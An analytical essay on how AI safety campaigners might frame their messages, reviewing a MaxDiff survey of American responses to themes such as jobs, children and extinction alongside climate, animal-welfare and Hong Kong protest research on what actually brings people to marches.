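AI safety groups might do better to talk about something other than extinction if personal grievances bring people out more readily than warnings about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and test it. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, and the others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank.

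An online survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The messages were written to be similar in length, and the answers were weighted so that the sample resembled the country in age, sex, region, education and 2024 vote.

The survey used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In each question, respondents saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Each respondent answered 15 questions, for a total of 15,945, and each message appeared about 3,500 times. In its simplest form, a message's score is the number of times people picked it as most compelling, minus the number of times they picked it as least compelling, divided by the number of times it appeared. For example, a message picked as most compelling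 1,200 times and least compelling 700 times in 3,500 appearances would score 0.14.

Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. Messages about weapons did moderately well, while people more often rejected those about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second worst in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth out of six. The messages about children had the most consistent scores, so their success depended least on wording.

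MaxDiff forces people to choose between messages, which stops them from rating everything highly. But every question also produces one winner and one loser, so the scores must average zero even if all 18 messages are excellent. The messages about extinction came last, which shows that people preferred the others, but not whether a message about extinction would work better than no message, because every group saw messages. For the same reason, the scores cannot be converted into a percentage of people who would sign a petition.

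Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One of the three on mental health began, "AI was a good therapist", and described a user who had come to doubt what was real. People disliked it so much that it pulled down the theme's average, while the other two averaged about zero. Different wording might also have changed the result for existential risk, although that theme did poorly in an earlier Seismic survey of five countries, which makes its low rank more believable.

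Trippenbach and colleagues studied which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they did not observe anyone doing either. Participants in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the danger with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Jobs, the theme that scored highest, might therefore do badly at getting people to act. Children look like a better choice, because parents at least have a school or a company to complain to.

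### Why popularity is a poor guide to marches

A message that most people find unappealing can still be the best one for filling a march, because a march needs so few people. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 people hear each of two messages. The one about jobs appeals to 40,000 of them, and one in 2,000 of those marches, which makes 20 marchers. The one about extinction appeals to only 10,000, but one in 200 of those marches, which makes 50. A survey could correctly rank the jobs message far ahead even though the extinction message brought out more people.

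The threat of extinction may be part of what brings people to AI protests. All three London marchers whom Yeni Şafak interviewed in November talked about extinction, and the signs that Anews describes included "AI is an extinction threat". PauseAI presumably attracts people who care about extinction, so these examples aren't evidence that the message would work on others. But a group that stopped talking about extinction to please the average voter could lose the people who now turn up.

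Coxon's post also fits poorly with the MaxDiff result, because his warning that AI could kill everyone attracted more attention than any other message about AI that year. Coxon had worked at both companies and had given up money to leave. The survey's messages were anonymous, so campaigners can't use the results to judge how much the choice of messenger matters.

Trippenbach and colleagues also argue against talking about extinction because people avoid reminders of their own death, misjudge exponential growth and pay more attention to things they can connect with their own lives. They accept that they have no direct experimental evidence that these psychological mechanisms affect warnings about AI. To explain why *The Day After*, the 1983 film about nuclear war, succeeded anyway, they point out that many people then alive remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This explanation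 fits Europe better than the United States, where the film had its largest audience but most people had never lived in a bombed city.

Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiments suggest that campaigners may not have to choose between warning about immediate harms and warning about catastrophe. The researchers gave participants in the United States and Britain news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. People were more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe whichever headlines they read, which agrees with the MaxDiff ranking. But headlines about catastrophe did not reduce their other worries. Unlike MaxDiff, which makes people choose between worries, these experiments let them report both. A campaign could therefore begin with children's safety and mention extinction later, with little apparent loss of public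 concern. The experiments measured opinion, so they don't show whether either message would get people to a march.

Worry about jobs and worry about civilisation can be connected, as the case of Hunter Glenn shows. Glenn, a copywriter, lost his job soon after his employer began to use AI, and suspected that AI was the reason. He marched in San Francisco in July and later joined a protest outside Anthropic. He told the Los Angeles Times that the threat to jobs was very real but that he was more worried about the threat to civilisation. Nobody knows how common it is for people who lose work to AI to share both worries, but the case for starting with jobs depends on it.

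### Whether nearer harms lead to stronger rules

Trippenbach and colleagues want to turn public anger over present harms into rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. For example, lawmakers upset about chatbots and suicide might require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits and protect whistleblowers, and these rules would also apply to a dangerously capable model. They compare this with environmental policy, where campaigns on air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one agenda. They agree with Leicht that a popular movement specifically about catastrophic risk would be a mistake, but they think some kind of public movement is necessary.

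The paper concedes that such campaigns might stop at shallow measures like age limits on chatbots. The dispute over AI in schools has moved in that direction so far. Google announced on election day that it would turn off its AI tools for school systems unless administrators chose to turn them on, and New York City enacted a one-year moratorium on generative AI for many younger pupils. A coalition of parents wants a two-year pause in all the city's public schools. Even if the parents get everything they ask for, Google can keep training more powerful models. But it is too early to call the strategy a failure, because lawmakers could still respond to the lawsuits with broader rules.

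The paper also tries to identify the people most likely to act. It sorts respondents to the five-country survey into 20 groups, based on where they placed themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements, and recommends two of them. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI eagerly but fear for their jobs, and they protest more than most people. "World Guardians" are older and better off, sign petitions and worry about society as a whole. The second group is more promising for AI safety because its members already worry about large, impersonal dangers such as climate change. People in both groups say they take part in civic action generally, but nobody has yet shown that they would do so over AI.

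### What got climate and animal supporters to act

Climate researchers have done more to measure action separately from opinion. In *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer raised belief in it the most, by 2.3%. Having people write a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. To measure effort, the researchers gave participants a tedious on-screen task and paid for real trees according to how much of it they completed. None of the interventions increased how much of the task people completed, and several reduced it.

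Frightening and gloomy messages were the best at getting people to share information, increasing sharing by 12.1%, but they did not get more trees planted. Similarly, an enormous number of people shared Coxon's warning, but few went to a protest. The comparison is loose, because planting trees in a survey is different from marching, but in both cases a count of shares would have made the message look more effective than it was.

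Goldwert and colleagues later tested how 17 interventions affected climate advocacy among about 31,000 Americans. The most consistently effective one told people that acting together works and that taking part feels good, and it increased some forms of advocacy by up to ten percentage points. Dwelling on the threat had discouraged the nuclear campaigners of the 1980s, so messages about AI might also work better if they focused less on how bad a catastrophe would be and more on what protesters have achieved. However, AI safety has fewer achievements to describe than the climate movement has.

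Animal advocates can point to a more modest success. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) randomly assigned 1,332 university students to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. The share of campus purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52% among the others. The discussion changed what students bought, but they were going to buy lunch anyway and only had to choose something else, while going to a march means giving up an afternoon.

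Friends may matter more than arguments in getting people to a march, although this varies by cause. James Jasper and Jane Poulsen surveyed animal rights and anti-nuclear protesters for *Recruiting Strangers and Friends* (1995). Anti-nuclear protesters had more often come through people they knew, while animal rights protesters had more often come as strangers after a "moral shock" from something they had read or seen, such as a picture of an animal in a laboratory. AI safety has no such pictures, so it probably has to rely more on friends. But the survey covered only people who had turned up, and many others may have seen the same kind of upsetting material and stayed home.

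The best experiments on actual attendance studied pro-democracy marches in Hong Kong rather than climate or animal welfare protests. In 2016, economists told some Hong Kong students how many other students planned to join a march. Students who learned that more were going than they had thought became less likely to go themselves, as Olson's free-rider argument predicts. In a later experiment, many of the same economists paid randomly chosen students to count the crowd at a march, which meant attending it. Those students were more likely to attend the next year's march without payment, but only if enough of their classmates had also been chosen.

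Protesters in Hong Kong faced risks that protesters in London do not, so these results may not transfer well. If they do, a promise that 100,000 people will march in Washington may persuade some supporters that they can stay at home. PauseAI might gain more by asking each marcher to bring two friends. It could test this cheaply before the next march by asking half of its local groups to do this, giving the other half its usual publicity, and comparing turnout.
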